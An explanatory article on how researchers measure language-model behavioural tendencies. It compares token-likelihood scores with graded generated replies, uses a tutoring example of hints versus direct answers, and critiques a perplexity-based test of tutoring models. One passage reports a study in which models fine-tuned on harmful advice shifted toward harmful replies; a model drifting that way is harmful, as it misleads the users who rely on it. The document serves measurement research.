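# Measuring behavioural tendencies in language models: token likelihoods compared with graded outputs

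## What is being measured, and the two ways of measuring it

A language model can usually respond to the same request in more than one way. When a student asks for help with homework, the model may state the answer or offer a hint. Its behavioural tendency is how often, or how strongly, it responds in one of these ways. Researchers measure such tendencies to find out, for example, whether a tutoring program teaches students or only gives them answers, or whether a round of training has made a model more likely to give harmful advice.

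Researchers measure a language model's behavioural tendencies in two main ways. With a likelihood-based measure, they write an example of each kind of response in advance (a reference response) and compute how probable each one is under the model, which generates no text. With a generated-output measure, the model generates responses, and people, fixed rules or a second model label them. The behaviour rate is the share of these responses that show the behaviour under stated prompts and settings. Both measures draw on the same underlying probabilities, but whether they agree depends partly on how the model turns those probabilities into text.

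### How a model produces a response

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, but a German sentence in the textbook has 12 words and 27 tokens. At each step, the model's neural network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

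The textbook's example is the fragment "So long and thanks for", simplified to a vocabulary of four tokens. The token "all" has a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. The program that runs the model picks one of these tokens and adds it to the text, and the network then computes new probabilities for the longer text. This repeats until the program picks a special token that marks the end of the response. A reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred choices, each of which depends on all the earlier ones.

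Programs most often choose by sampling, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to its probability. In the example, "all" would come up in about 44 draws out of 100 and "that" in about 8. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token every time, so the same model with the same context always produces the same text, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as generic and often repetitive. Plain sampling can produce strange sentences, because the vocabulary contains so many odd tokens that together they come up fairly often, even though each one is improbable.

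Temperature is a setting that moves the model between these extremes. The program divides every score by the temperature, τ, before applying softmax, so the probabilities become softmax(*u*/τ), where *u* is the list of scores. At τ = 1 nothing changes. A smaller τ widens the gaps between the scores, which raises the top token's probability. The probability of "all" rises from .44 to .59 at τ = 0.5 and to .95 at τ = 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. A large τ makes the probabilities more equal, and at τ = 10 all four are between .23 and .27.

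The measured rate of a behaviour therefore depends on the decoding settings. A researcher who counts how often the model continues with "all" will find about 44 cases in 100 at temperature 1, about 59 at temperature 0.5, and 100 with greedy decoding, although the network and its scores are the same each time. If the researcher instead computes a score from the unscaled probabilities, it is .44 at every setting.

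A researcher can also use the probabilities to score text that the model did not write. After "So long and thanks for all", the token "the" has a probability of .77, so the continuation "all the" has a probability of .44 × .77, or about .34. Someone who sampled two tokens many times at temperature 1 would see "all the" in about 34 continuations out of 100. Scoring and counting therefore give about the same probability for two fixed words. But a tutor's hint can be worded in thousands of ways, and scoring one wording gives the probability of that wording alone.

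### Tendency and capability

A capability is something a model can do, whereas a tendency concerns what it does when it could have done otherwise. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines a propensity as a systematic tendency to produce particular behaviours, and its examples include stereotyping and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

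They also give the difference a mathematical form. A standard model from educational testing treats the chance of success on a task as

P(success) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)),

where θ is the ability of the person or system taking the test, *b* is the difficulty of the task, *a* sets how steeply the curve climbs and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The curve only rises, so more ability never hurts. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one. The result is a hill: success is likely within an "ideal band" and becomes less likely on either side of it.

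In tutoring, the best amount of guidance lies between the extremes, so a higher score for guidance is not always better. A tutor that always gives the answer does the student's thinking, but one that never gives it leaves some students stuck. Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models*, used simulated tutoring dialogues in which the tutor was instructed to give the solution if the student still could not find it after several attempts.

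Tests can easily confuse tendency with capability. A model that gives no hint may be unable to write a useful one, or it may be able to but answer outright anyway, and counting hints cannot distinguish the two cases. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues list this confusion among the faults of existing propensity tests. To avoid it, they wrote easy multiple-choice questions, so that a wrong choice would reflect a tendency more than a lack of skill. In their example, a system biased toward red objects must choose the pot with more money, where the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101. Even a slight bias is enough to make it choose wrongly, however good its arithmetic. In their experiments, propensity and capability together predicted performance better than either did alone. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of what models would do if they had access to dangerous tools, likewise found that general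 capability was largely independent of the propensity for unsafe behaviour.

In tutoring, too, what a model can do differs from what it does by default. According to Sonkar and colleagues, models without training for teaching often give immediate answers. In *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025), researchers explicitly told the tutor model to write hints without revealing the final answer. For most languages, the share of helpful hints that contained the answer was close to zero, though it exceeded 2% in Thai and Swahili. The researchers checked only for the answer word for word, so they would have missed hints that gave it away in other terms. Even so, models seem able to withhold answers that they would often give without that instruction.

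### One question and two replies

Suppose a student asks a tutoring model which part of a plant cell makes sugar from sunlight. The model could give a direct answer, such as "The chloroplast does." It could also give scaffolded guidance, which means tutoring by hints, questions and smaller steps that leave the student to reach the answer. For example, it could ask, "What makes leaves green, and where in the cell would you find it?" Sonkar and colleagues draw the same contrast, using problems on topics from OpenStax college biology textbooks.

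A researcher using a likelihood-based measure would give the model the student's question followed by "The chloroplast does", record the probability of each token in that reply, and combine the probabilities into a single score. The researcher would then do the same with the question about leaves and take the higher score as the sign of which way the model leans. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) applies this procedure to multiple-choice questions. The researchers ran each question through the model with each of the four option letters as the answer, and took the letter with the highest average log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability) as the model's choice. Sonkar and colleagues scored whole tutoring replies, using a test based on perplexity, a length-adjusted measure of how improbable a text is under the model.

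With a generated-output measure, the researcher would send the model only the student's question, perhaps a hundred times, and a grader would label each reply. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) scores a reply 1, for answer leakage, if it states the answer or a key intermediate result the student was expected to derive, and 0 if it asks a question or gives a directional hint without revealing either. By this rubric, "The chloroplast does" scores 1 and the question about leaves scores 0. If 70 of the hundred replies named the chloroplast, the rate of direct answers would be 70%.

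Two labels are coarse, and *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) uses a five-point scale. The chloroplast reply would get a 1, for direct telling. The question about leaves might get a 4 if it matched the step where this student was stuck, but a grader who thought it made the answer obvious would give it a 3. A long explanation that contains the answer and ends with a perfunctory question gets a 2. Neither reference response resembles that explanation, so a researcher who scored only those two would not find out how often the model writes explanations like it.

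### Training and judge models

Much of the evidence about tendencies comes from comparing a model before and after further training, which changes the token probabilities behind both measures. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict suitable responses to example prompts, token by token. A developer could use it to make a tutor produce more guiding replies, but the examples don't show the model what to avoid.

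Preference optimisation trains a model on contrasting responses. Each training item contains a prompt and two responses, one that people or another model chose and one that they rejected, and training makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. For the student's question about plant cells, the chosen response would be the question about leaves, and the rejected one would be "The chloroplast does". A likelihood-based measure might well score the same pair, and the test would then be nearly identical to the training target. Jurafsky and Martin warn of a related danger in machine translation, where developers who tune a system to an automatic score may improve incidental features that raise the score without improving the quality it was meant to track.

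A judge model, or judge, is a language model that labels or scores another model's responses against written criteria, such as the tutoring rubrics above. Researchers use judges because human rating is slow and expensive, and they often check a judge against expert raters on a small sample. Raw agreement with the experts can make a judge look better than it is. If 90 of 100 replies are direct answers, a judge that labels every reply "direct" will match the experts 90% of the time without distinguishing anything. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models and found that raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than chance-corrected agreement for all of them. Some judges also moved up to 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks, so good results elsewhere are weak evidence that a judge can be trusted with tutoring replies.

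### Agreement between the measures, and agreement with use

A school choosing a tutoring model, or a developer about to release one, wants to know which measure predicts what the model will do with a user. They could check whether a model that assigns the guiding reply a higher likelihood also writes guiding replies more often, but this may not show which measure is the better predictor. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for misgendering, where the behaviour can come down to a single pronoun. Its derivation shows that some disagreement is to be expected even there, because sampling does not always pick the likeliest token.

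Whether either measure matches behaviour in use is a separate question, and harder to answer. A deployed tutor may have a long system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation), many earlier turns of dialogue, and a student who pleads for the answer. Two measures that start from the same bare question could agree about the first turn and both be wrong about the eighth. Sonkar and colleagues provide some evidence that the turn matters. They checked how often their models made the right tutoring decisions, such as how to assess a student's reply and what to do next. For a Llama model after supervised fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 75% to 60% by the eighth round of conversation.

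The results also depend on the form of the test. *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry, 2026) compared what 25 models reported about themselves on personality questionnaires with the advice they gave in realistic scenarios. The models wrote the advice freely, and a judge matched it to one of two courses of action. Models often reported low impulsiveness but leaned toward impulsive advice. The scenarios are closer to everyday use than a questionnaire is, so the advice is probably the better guide to how models behave in practice. But a language model wrote the scenarios, human annotators checked them, and no real user had asked for the advice.

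## How a tendency is computed from token likelihoods

A researcher scores a reference response, such as "The chloroplast does.", by adding it to the end of the prompt, which is everything the model would see before it replies, and running the whole text through the network. A program then looks up the probability the network gave each token of the response.

Scoring an existing reply takes less time than generating one, because the network can compute its predictions for all positions in a single run, or forward pass, instead of running again for every token. The prediction at each position still depends only on the tokens before it. The program feeds in the researcher's tokens even where the model would have chosen others, a practice called teacher forcing.

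*Custom Model Backend*, a guide to LM Evaluation Harness, describes how this open-source program for testing language models scores a continuation given a context. The program discards the predictions for the context and returns the summed log-probability of the continuation. It also reports whether greedy decoding would have produced exactly that continuation.

Suppose the tokenizer splits the direct answer into five tokens: "The", " chlor", "oplast", " does" and the full stop. If their probabilities are .20, .25, .98, .45 and .84, the probability of the whole reply is their product, about .018. The product for a long reply can be too small for a computer to store accurately, so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Here the natural logarithms are −1.61, −1.39, −0.02, −0.80 and −0.17, which add up to about −4.

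### Sum, mean and perplexity

For a prompt *x* and a response *y* with *n* tokens, the summed log-likelihood is

ℓ(*y* | *x*) = Σₜ log P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁), for *t* = 1 to *n*.

Dividing by the number of tokens gives the mean log-likelihood, and the exponential of its negative is the perplexity:

*q*(*y* | *x*) = ℓ(*y* | *x*) / *n*

PPL(*y* | *x*) = exp(−*q*(*y* | *x*)).

A response with a higher mean log-likelihood always has a lower perplexity, so the two measures rank responses the same way. However, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) uses "perplexity" only for the average over all the tokens in a dataset, and treats the likelihood of a response to a given input as a separate measurement. Tests of tendencies need the likelihood of the response, because the likelihood of the prompt's own tokens doesn't show how the model would reply.

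Now suppose the guiding reply has 20 tokens and a log-likelihood of −12.

| | Direct answer | Guiding reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 5 | 20 |
| Summed log-likelihood | −4 | −12 |
| Probability of the exact text | 1.8% | 0.0006% |
| Mean log-likelihood | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Perplexity | 2.23 | 1.82 |

The sum favours the direct answer and the mean favours guidance, although both are computed from the same token probabilities. The sum measures how probable the exact text is, and the direct answer is about 3,000 times more probable. The mean measures how predictable the tokens are on average, and the guiding reply's tokens are somewhat more predictable. The guiding reply is still less probable as a whole because it has four times as many tokens.

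Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so summed log-likelihoods tend to favour short replies. This is a serious problem in tutoring, where direct answers are often shorter than hints. The usual remedy is to divide by length, but Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that this frequently over-corrects on multiple-choice tests and creates a bias toward longer answers. One likely reason is that the later words of a sentence are easier to predict than the first few, which raises the mean log-likelihood of a long reply. Oostermeijer proposes computing each candidate's probability with an explicit prior assumption about how probable answers of each length are. This method needs no further runs of the model and showed less length bias than either the sum or the mean. However, the tests used multiple-choice benchmarks, and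 tutoring replies can differ in length much more than exam options do.

The mean also depends on the tokenizer. If a second model gave both replies the same total log-likelihoods but its tokenizer split the guiding reply into 14 tokens, that reply's mean would be −0.86, and the direct answer would have the higher mean. EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* gives this dependence as the reason the group's testing program does not report token means. The program divides by the number of bytes instead, which is the same for every model. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* starts from published perplexities, recovers the total by multiplying the number of tokens by the logarithm of the perplexity, then adjusts the scores to a common tokenization. Tokenization can matter even within one model. In the example, "oplast" is almost certain after " chlor", so splitting the word adds a token with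 a log-probability near zero and raises the direct answer's mean.

### Margins, changes and shares

The likelihood margin turns two scores into one. With *g* for the guiding reply and *d* for the direct answer, it is

*S*(*x*) = *q*(*g* | *x*) − *q*(*d* | *x*).

In the example, the margin is −0.6 − (−0.8) = 0.2, and a positive value favours guidance. Using sums instead of means would give a margin of −8.

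Researchers who want to know what a round of training did can compare the margin before and after:

Δ*S*(*x*) = *S*(*x*) in the trained model − *S*(*x*) in the baseline model.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026) used this formula in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* on three versions of a small Qwen model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. Each pair of reference responses contained a harmless and a harmful reply to the same prompt. On the 50 pairs they used to develop their method, the margin moved toward the harmful reply by an average of 0.41 to 0.47 per token, depending on the version. On ten further pairs, it moved by about 0.29.

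The change in margin is often easier to interpret than the margin itself. A long reply or a rare word lowers the score in both models, and much of that effect cancels out in the change. But the change doesn't show which reply now scores higher. If a tutor's margin rises from −0.9 to −0.4, training has moved it toward guidance, but the direct answer still scores higher. Haseeb and Tahir note that their measure does not directly estimate how often a model writes harmful replies, which they tested separately. All their reference responses came from the version trained on medical advice, so the scores may partly reflect how familiar that version's style was to each model.

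Some researchers convert the two scores into a share:

share of *g* = exp(*s*(*g*)) / (exp(*s*(*g*)) + exp(*s*(*d*))),

where *s* is either the sum or the mean. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, use the same formula for any number of answer options. With sums, the share of the guiding reply in the example is 0.03%. With means, it is 55%.

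Neither share is a probability over all possible responses, so 55% is not the chance that the model will guide the student. The share based on sums shows how often the guiding reply would come up if the model could produce only these two texts. Their combined probability is 1.8%, and the formula leaves out everything else the model might write, including differently worded answers, other hints and long explanations. The share based on means isn't a probability even within the pair, because scores divided by length no longer correspond to the probabilities of whole texts. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) recommends measuring the total probability of the listed answers, which would show how much a two-way share leaves out.

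### Letters, full texts and chat formats

The researcher also has to decide what to put in the prompt and which tokens to score. Qian and colleagues compare three formats for multiple-choice questions. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the program scores the full text of each answer. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt also lists the answers with letters, and the program scores only the letters. In a hybrid format, the prompt lists the answers without letters, and the program scores their full text.

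Scoring a letter avoids the length problem, since each letter is normally a single token, but it changes the task. Given a prompt that offers "A: state the answer" and "B: give a hint", the model chooses between two descriptions of teaching, whereas a tutor in a real lesson has no list of options. *Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) makes the same objection to multiple-choice questions in general, and reports that the most likely letter often differed from the model's written answer. It also cites earlier studies in which the order of the options changed the results. A model that tends to choose A would seem to favour whichever behaviour is listed first, so a researcher should score both orders and average them.

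Small models may be unable to use the letter format. When Qian and colleagues compared set-ups that differed only in format on models with two billion parameters, the cloze format gave the more informative scores in 76% of comparisons and the letter format in 20%. In three larger models, the figures were 61% and 38%. These were base models, which have had no training as assistants, and the tests measured knowledge and language skills, so the percentages may not apply to a chat model's tendencies.

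When comparing full replies, the program should score only the response tokens, since the prompt is the same for both. LM Evaluation Harness' *LM base class* specifies that the space between the prompt and the response belongs to the response, because many tokenizers treat " world" and "world" as different tokens. The researcher must also decide whether to score the special token that ends the reply. Including it limits the score for "The chloroplast does." to the reply that stops there. Otherwise, the score also covers longer replies that begin with those words, such as one that goes on to ask the student a question.

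Chat models need a chat template, an arrangement of markers that shows where the system prompt, the user's message and the model's reply begin and end, because developers train them on text in that format. If the researcher leaves the markers out, the model processes the student's question as ordinary text and may assign a higher likelihood to a second exam question than to any reply. Reasoning models normally write out their reasoning before they answer. If the researcher places a reference response directly after the prompt, that step is skipped, so the response's score may differ from the one it would have received after the model's own reasoning.

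These choices can reverse a conclusion. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models, each trained on a different collection of text, with two plausible set-ups. One used the cloze format, no length correction and simple accuracy. The other used letters, division by the number of characters and the probability of the correct answer. The two set-ups ranked the models in largely opposite orders, and the model that came first under one came last under the other. The set-ups also differed in how they combined scores from different tests, so the comparison doesn't show which choice caused most of the change.

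### Competition between wordings

Another problem is that a model can express the same answer in many ways. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may give nearly all the probability to kinds of bath, but most of it to "Bathtub", which is not on the list. Since probabilities add up to one, less is left for "Whirlpool bath", and "Puddle" can be the most probable of the four options.

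Trivial differences in wording can greatly change an answer's likelihood. When Holtzman and colleagues asked GPT-3 why a bar had closed, "it was 3 AM" had a log-likelihood of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. The second answer was some 50 times less probable, although it explains the closure just as well. When they instead scored "the bar closed" after each explanation, the log-likelihood was about −12 both times, because the scored words were the same and the explanations no longer competed for probability.

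Scoring single texts therefore favours answers that have few paraphrases. In tutoring, that probably helps the direct answer again, because there are few ways to say that the answer is the chloroplast, whereas a hint could start from leaves, sunlight, pigments or the student's last lesson. In the worked example, it would take about 3,000 different hints, each as probable as the one on the researcher's list, to match the probability of the single direct answer.

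Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing the probability of an answer after the question by its probability without the question:

corrected score = P(*y* | *x*) / P(*y* | *x*₀),

where *x*₀ is a short neutral text such as "? the answer is:". "Whirlpool bath" is an unlikely phrase in general, but the question makes it far more likely than it was, so its corrected score is high. The correction requires one more run of the model for each answer. On a set of science questions, it raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33% with sums, or 44% with means, to 58%. It did worse on a test of how well stories and descriptions continue, where the same model scored 54% with the correction and 77% with means. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this test depends more on whether an ending makes sense in itself than on how well it fits the beginning.

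Later work weakens the case for the correction. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that it generally lowered accuracy for models that do better when the prompt lists the options, and they expected such models to become more common as more developers trained models to follow instructions. They also worked out when competing wordings cannot affect the result. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of .55 and "puddle" .35, only .10 remains for everything else. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be .45, still below "whirlpool bath". This test is useful when the prompt lists the options, but it cannot rule out an effect on whole tutoring replies. In the worked example, 98% of the probability lies outside the two texts, far more than the gap between them.

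The correction also has a drawback when used to measure tendencies. A tutor that responds to almost anything with "What do you think?" gives that sentence a high probability with or without the question. Dividing the first probability by the second brings the score down to about 1, as if the model had no particular inclination to say it. A test of knowledge should ignore such habits, but a researcher studying tendencies may want to measure them. Writing several reference responses for each behaviour is safer, although no list will include every hint.

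### Cost, repeatability and access

Lyu and colleagues say likelihood scoring is popular mainly because it takes little computation. A researcher can score thousands of pairs without generating any replies or needing human raters or a judge model to label the results. The scores are also repeatable, because the procedure involves no randomness. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* reports an experiment in which a Llama model with eight billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions under different personas, such as a woman or a refugee. Its accuracy varied less with likelihood scoring than with generated answers (an average standard deviation of 0.013 against 0.020). The difference is modest and comes from one model, and a stable score can still fail to predict what the model would write.

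A likelihood score is also continuous, so it can register a change too small to alter the model's answer, which a count of right and wrong answers would miss. In *Recompute or Reuse?*, Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) used margins for this reason. They showed each model an image with reasoning it had written earlier about a different image, and measured whether the margin favoured the answer that fitted the current image or the old one. As they deleted more of the evidence in the old reasoning, the share of cases in which the margin favoured the current answer rose steadily in all 16 models.

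Computing a tendency from token likelihoods requires the probabilities of text that the researcher supplies. With an open-weight model, whose parameters are published, the researcher can run the network and read every value. NVIDIA's *Log-Probability Evaluation* shows how to do this with a model on one's own server, given the matching tokenizer. Commercial interfaces are more restrictive. OpenAI's chat interface can return log-probabilities, but only for tokens the model has written, and OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that support for such options differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. Yandex Cloud documents a similar setting that accepts values from 0 to 20 and does not work with every model.

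If an interface lists the most probable tokens at each position, a researcher may be able to compare the probabilities of A and B as a model's first token, provided that both are on the list. A researcher can't score a 20-token hint that the model did not write if the interface gives likelihoods only for the model's own output. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* studied five models but compared likelihood scores with generated answers only in the Llama model, which the researchers could run on their own machines.

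## Perplexity as a test of guidance versus direct answers in tutoring models

Sonkar and colleagues compared several ways of training open-weight versions of Llama, Mistral and Zephyr as college biology tutors, to see whether training made the models more inclined to guide students. Their 2024 paper appears to be the first to use perplexity for this purpose. In the abstract, they call comparing perplexities "a robust metric for pedagogical alignment", their term for a preference for scaffolded guidance over direct answers. The perplexities show that training changed the models considerably. It is much less certain whether training changed how often they give answers away, because the paper does not report this.

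### The tutor's labelled actions

The tutor follows a template from *CLASS* (Sonkar, Basu Mallick and colleagues, 2023), an earlier project that fine-tuned a model on 648 mock conversations between a student and a tutor, all written by GPT-4. Before each message, the tutor assesses the student's answer and picks an action from a numbered list. In the 2024 paper, a complete reply has five fields: the evaluation, the action number, the state of the current subproblem, the subproblem itself and the message to the student.

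Four of the actions matter for the perplexity test.

| Student's answer | Guidance | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Action 1: point out the mistake and offer hints | Action 2: give the solution if the student still can't answer after several attempts |
| Partly correct | Action 4: acknowledge the correct parts and help with the rest | Action 5: give the solution if the student still can't answer after several attempts |

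In one of the paper's examples, a student says that the vacuole in a plant cell stores energy. A tutor that gives guidance replies that this is close but contains a mix-up and invites another guess, while a tutor that gives the solution replies that vacuoles store water and nutrients. The template's rules delay the solution, so action 2 can never come before action 1, nor action 5 before action 4.

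Sonkar and colleagues built their test on this rule. They took the first point in a conversation where the tutor used action 1 and had GPT-4 write an action 2 reply there instead. They did the same with actions 4 and 5. The two replies in each pair follow the same conversation history, but one is a hint that belongs there and the other is a solution that comes too early.

They then computed the perplexity of the replies under four versions of each model. The base version is the developer's original chat model, without training as a tutor. The fine-tuned version was trained on GPT-4's tutoring conversations. The other two had further training with a preference optimisation method, either direct preference optimisation (DPO) or Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). One sentence in the paper refers to responses "generated by" the models, but the pairs existed before the scoring, so every version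 was presumably given the same texts.

The researchers also used GPT-4 for the preference training. One copy of GPT-4 played a student, while a second copy and the fine-tuned model each replied as the tutor. When the two tutors differed in their evaluation, action or subproblem state, the researchers marked GPT-4's reply as the preferred one because they assumed GPT-4 was the better teacher.

### What the perplexities show

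The likelihood margin per token is the difference between the logarithms of two perplexities. For the fine-tuned Mistral model, the hint has a perplexity of 2.06 and the solution 5.51, so the margin is ln 5.51 − ln 2.06, or about 0.98. The hint's tokens are, on average, about 2.7 times as probable as the solution's. This conversion is approximate because the published figures are averages over many replies. If the researchers averaged the perplexities, a few very improbable replies could have raised the published figures.

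| Model | Perplexity of hint (action 1) | Perplexity of solution (action 2) | Log gap, actions 1 and 2 | Log gap, actions 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 2.02 | 2.04 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 1.77 | 2.44 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Llama, DPO | 1.70 | 2.45 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Llama, KTO | 1.74 | 2.48 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mistral, base | 2.11 | 2.06 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 2.06 | 5.51 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
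| Mistral, DPO | 1.86 | 5.49 | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| Mistral, KTO | 1.90 | 5.01 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Zephyr, base | 2.05 | 2.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Zephyr, fine-tuned | 2.09 | 13.90 | 1.89 | 1.79 |
| Zephyr, DPO | 1.91 | 16.44 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Zephyr, KTO | 1.97 | 16.76 | 2.14 | 2.07 |

None of the base models shows a clear difference in perplexity between the hint and the solution. After fine-tuning, all three models assign lower perplexity to the hint for both pairs of actions, so training clearly changed the relative probability of these texts. If the gap were due to the solutions being longer or containing rarer words, the base models would probably have shown it too.

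Sonkar and colleagues write that fine-tuning shifts the models partly toward guidance, and that the preference-training methods DPO and KTO then "dramatically increase the perplexity gap" in Mistral and Zephyr. The table doesn't support this for Mistral, where DPO widened the gap only from 0.98 to 1.08 and KTO narrowed it slightly, to 0.97. The perplexities of actions 4 and 5 follow the same pattern. The result also holds without logarithms. The plain difference between Mistral's two perplexities was 3.45 after fine-tuning, 3.63 with DPO and 3.11 with KTO.

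Zephyr fits their description better, but "dramatically" is still too strong. DPO raised its log gap by 0.26, or about 14%. The difference between the raw perplexities grew by 23%, because perplexity is exponential and the same change in log-likelihood changes it more when it is already high. In all three models, fine-tuning before DPO produced between 87% and 91% of the total change from the base version to the DPO version.

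The source of DPO's small gain on Mistral was also unexpected. DPO made the hint easier to predict, lowering its perplexity from 2.06 to 1.86, but didn't make the premature solution any less likely (its perplexity went from 5.51 to 5.49). KTO made both replies more probable, and the solution slightly more so. The paper's table doesn't give the number of pairs or the spread of the scores, so we can't tell whether differences as small as 0.01 or even 0.10 would appear again in a second test.

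### Comparison with the accuracy of the labels

For the paper's other main measure, the models wrote complete replies in the template, and the researchers checked the evaluation, the action and the subproblem state against the expected labels. The percentages below are averages over these three fields.

| Model | Fine-tuned | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 64% | 77% | 75% |
| Mistral | 65% | 74% | 73% |
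| Zephyr | 23% | 73% | 75% |

Models with larger perplexity gaps did not consistently make better tutoring decisions. Of the three fine-tuned models, Zephyr had the largest gap, about six times Llama's, but it produced the right labels only 23% of the time, against Llama's 64%. Preference training then raised Zephyr's accuracy by 50 percentage points or more while increasing its gap by only about a seventh. The six preference-trained models all had accuracies between 73% and 77%, although their gaps ranged from 0.35 to 2.15.

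Within one model, the perplexity gap and accuracy usually change in the same direction. Both rose in five of the six comparisons between a fine-tuned model and its preference-trained version. The exception is Mistral with KTO, whose accuracy rose by seven points while its gap shrank slightly. The perplexity gap may therefore be somewhat useful for detecting that a given model has changed, but it seems a poor guide to which of two different models makes better decisions.

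This evidence is suggestive at best, because label accuracy doesn't measure guidance either. To get the labels right, a model has to recognise whether the student's answer is correct and keep track of the subproblems. A tutor that never gave away an answer would still score poorly if it judged students' answers badly. Its low score would reflect poor capability, whereas the perplexity test is meant to measure a tendency.

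Format may also explain some of Zephyr's low score. A model that writes a good hint but garbles the template could lose credit for all three fields. In the 2025 benchmarking study *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, the smallest model, Llama3-8B, gave suitable praise in 79% of its responses, compared with 66% for GPT-4o, and had the highest rating for its responses to student errors. But it used the required separators only 42% of the time and gave the required number of recommendations only 35% of the time, while GPT-4o did each 98% of the time. If fine-tuned Zephyr also taught well but failed on format, its 23% accuracy is a poor measure of its teaching, and the conflict with its perplexity gap mostly disappears.

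The accuracy figures also changed considerably between versions of the paper. Fine-tuned Mistral scored 35% in an earlier version and about 65% in the final one. The researchers had changed parts of the study in between, and the difference suggests that label accuracy depends heavily on details of the training or the test. The F1 scores, which combine how many of a label's true cases a model finds with how often it is right when it uses that label, are lower than the accuracies. Llama with DPO has an accuracy of 77% but an average F1 score of 0.57. One likely reason is that the models handle common labels well and rare ones badly. If the actions that give a solution are among the rare ones, overall accuracy would largely miss errors in choosing between guidance and a direct answer, which is the decision that matters most here.

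A correct label also doesn't guarantee a suitable message. One training problem in *CLASS* asks which structure captures sunlight in photosynthesis. The hint calls it a specialised organelle found in plant cells, which leaves the student something to work out. But the feedback for a student who says "mitochondria" corrects the mistake and then names the chloroplast. A tutor that learned from such examples could record action 1, for which feedback and hints are the right response, and still give away the answer in its message. The accuracy measure would count the action as correct.

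### Other explanations for the gap

The simplest alternative explanation to a change in teaching style is familiarity with the training data. The prompt that *CLASS* used to create its conversations ends by telling the tutor to provide only hints, although it also allows a solution after several failed attempts. The hints in the perplexity test come from conversations of this kind, while GPT-4 wrote the premature solutions separately for the test. A fine-tuned model might therefore assign high probability to the hints because they resemble its training data, and low probability to the solutions because nothing in that data looked like them.

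The table partly answers this objection. In Mistral and Zephyr, fine-tuning left the perplexity of the action 1 hints almost unchanged, and Zephyr's rose slightly, from 2.05 to 2.09. Growing familiarity with the hints therefore can't explain the gap, which came almost entirely from the solutions. Narrow training may still have made any other kind of reply less probable, whether or not it gave the answer away. To test for this, the researchers could also have scored unusual hints, such as ones written by human teachers. If fine-tuning had made those improbable too, the gap would reflect style more than teaching.

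The size of Zephyr's gap is another reason for doubt. When a model scores a solution, the text is already fixed. Once the reply has stated that vacuoles store water, even a model that tends to give hints should be able to predict much of the rest of the sentence. A preference for guidance should therefore sharply lower the probability of a few tokens, mainly where the reply starts to give the answer, and have little effect on most of the others. Fine-tuning lowered the log-likelihood of solutions under Zephyr by about 1.89 per token, or about 95 in total for a 50-token solution. If three tokens accounted equally for that whole drop, each would have become about 50 trillion times less probable. It is more likely that fine-tuning lowered the probability of tokens throughout the text.

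The same calculation for Llama gives a total of about 9, which could come from three tokens each becoming about 20 times less probable. That is a plausible drop if the model's likely wording changed at a few points in the reply, so Llama's small gap may be better evidence of a change in teaching than Zephyr's large one. The 50-token length is only an assumption, but anyone with the models could check the argument by comparing the probabilities token by token. This would also show how much of the gap comes from the action number, if the scored text included it. Sonkar and colleagues' description of the test does not specify whether they scored the whole template or only the message to the student.

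A third problem is where the solutions appear. GPT-4 wrote each one for a point in the conversation where the tutor's rules forbid giving it, and the researchers say a solution never comes first in a properly conducted conversation. A model that had learned this order perfectly would assign the solution a very low probability after the student's first wrong answer, but might readily give it after the second. The test would record a strong tendency toward guidance, even though the student could get the solution just by answering wrong twice.

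The published test can't distinguish a model that gives the answer at the right time from one that never gives it, since both would get a high score. Scoring solutions at points where the rules call for them, after several failed attempts, would have separated the two. If the fine-tuned models assigned those solutions a high probability, they had learned when to give an answer. Otherwise they had learned to avoid solutions in general, which would be worse for a student who is stuck.

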